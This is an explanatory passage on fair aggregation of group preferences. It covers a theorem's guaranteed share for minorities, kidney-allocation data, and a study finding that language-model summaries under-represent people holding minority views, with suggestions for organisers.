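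The theorem also guarantees small groups very little, because the guaranteed share includes comparisons on which everyone agrees. A group with 10 percent of the voters could agree with the majority on a tenth of all comparisons, lose every dispute, and still receive its guaranteed share. In the researchers' data on who should receive donated kidneys, the rule matched the worst-placed of 404 participants on only about a third of comparisons, but this was 135 times the required share.

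The choice of rule made little difference in the three original datasets, because people's priorities were fairly similar. When the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most, the ordinary average gave the worst-placed person in the kidney data 0.3 times the required share, while the angular mean gave them 3.3 times. So the angular mean is most useful where groups strongly disagree, but a board should still check how often each group wins the disputed cases.

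### Who is missing from the summary?

Officials may see only a summary of the votes or comments. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI can make public deliberation possible for many thousands of people, partly by summarising what participants write. They also warn that such summaries often under-represent minority views.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this with 18 language models. In one part of the study, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their views differed from those of most Americans. The models summarised all the opinions on each subject, and a separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

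Every model in the study represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than it represented everyone else. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and up to 0.08 on tariffs, which is about the difference in overall quality between the best and worst models. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared randomly chosen people with the rest, which suggests that the effect is real.

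They also used software to find opinions with unusual content or reasoning, and most models represented these less well too. The people picked out by the software and those picked out by the participants overlapped by less than 10 percent. Some people who felt isolated had expressed quite common opinions, while a person who thought tariffs would start useful conversations about race didn't see this as a minority view. So organisers can't find everyone a summary neglects just by asking who feels outnumbered.

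One poor summary isn't enough to show that a group is always ignored, so organisers could score how well summaries on many different questions represent each person's views, and compare those scores with how often that person is outvoted. They could also ask the participants who have been outvoted most often to correct a draft summary before it goes to the officials who will write the rule.
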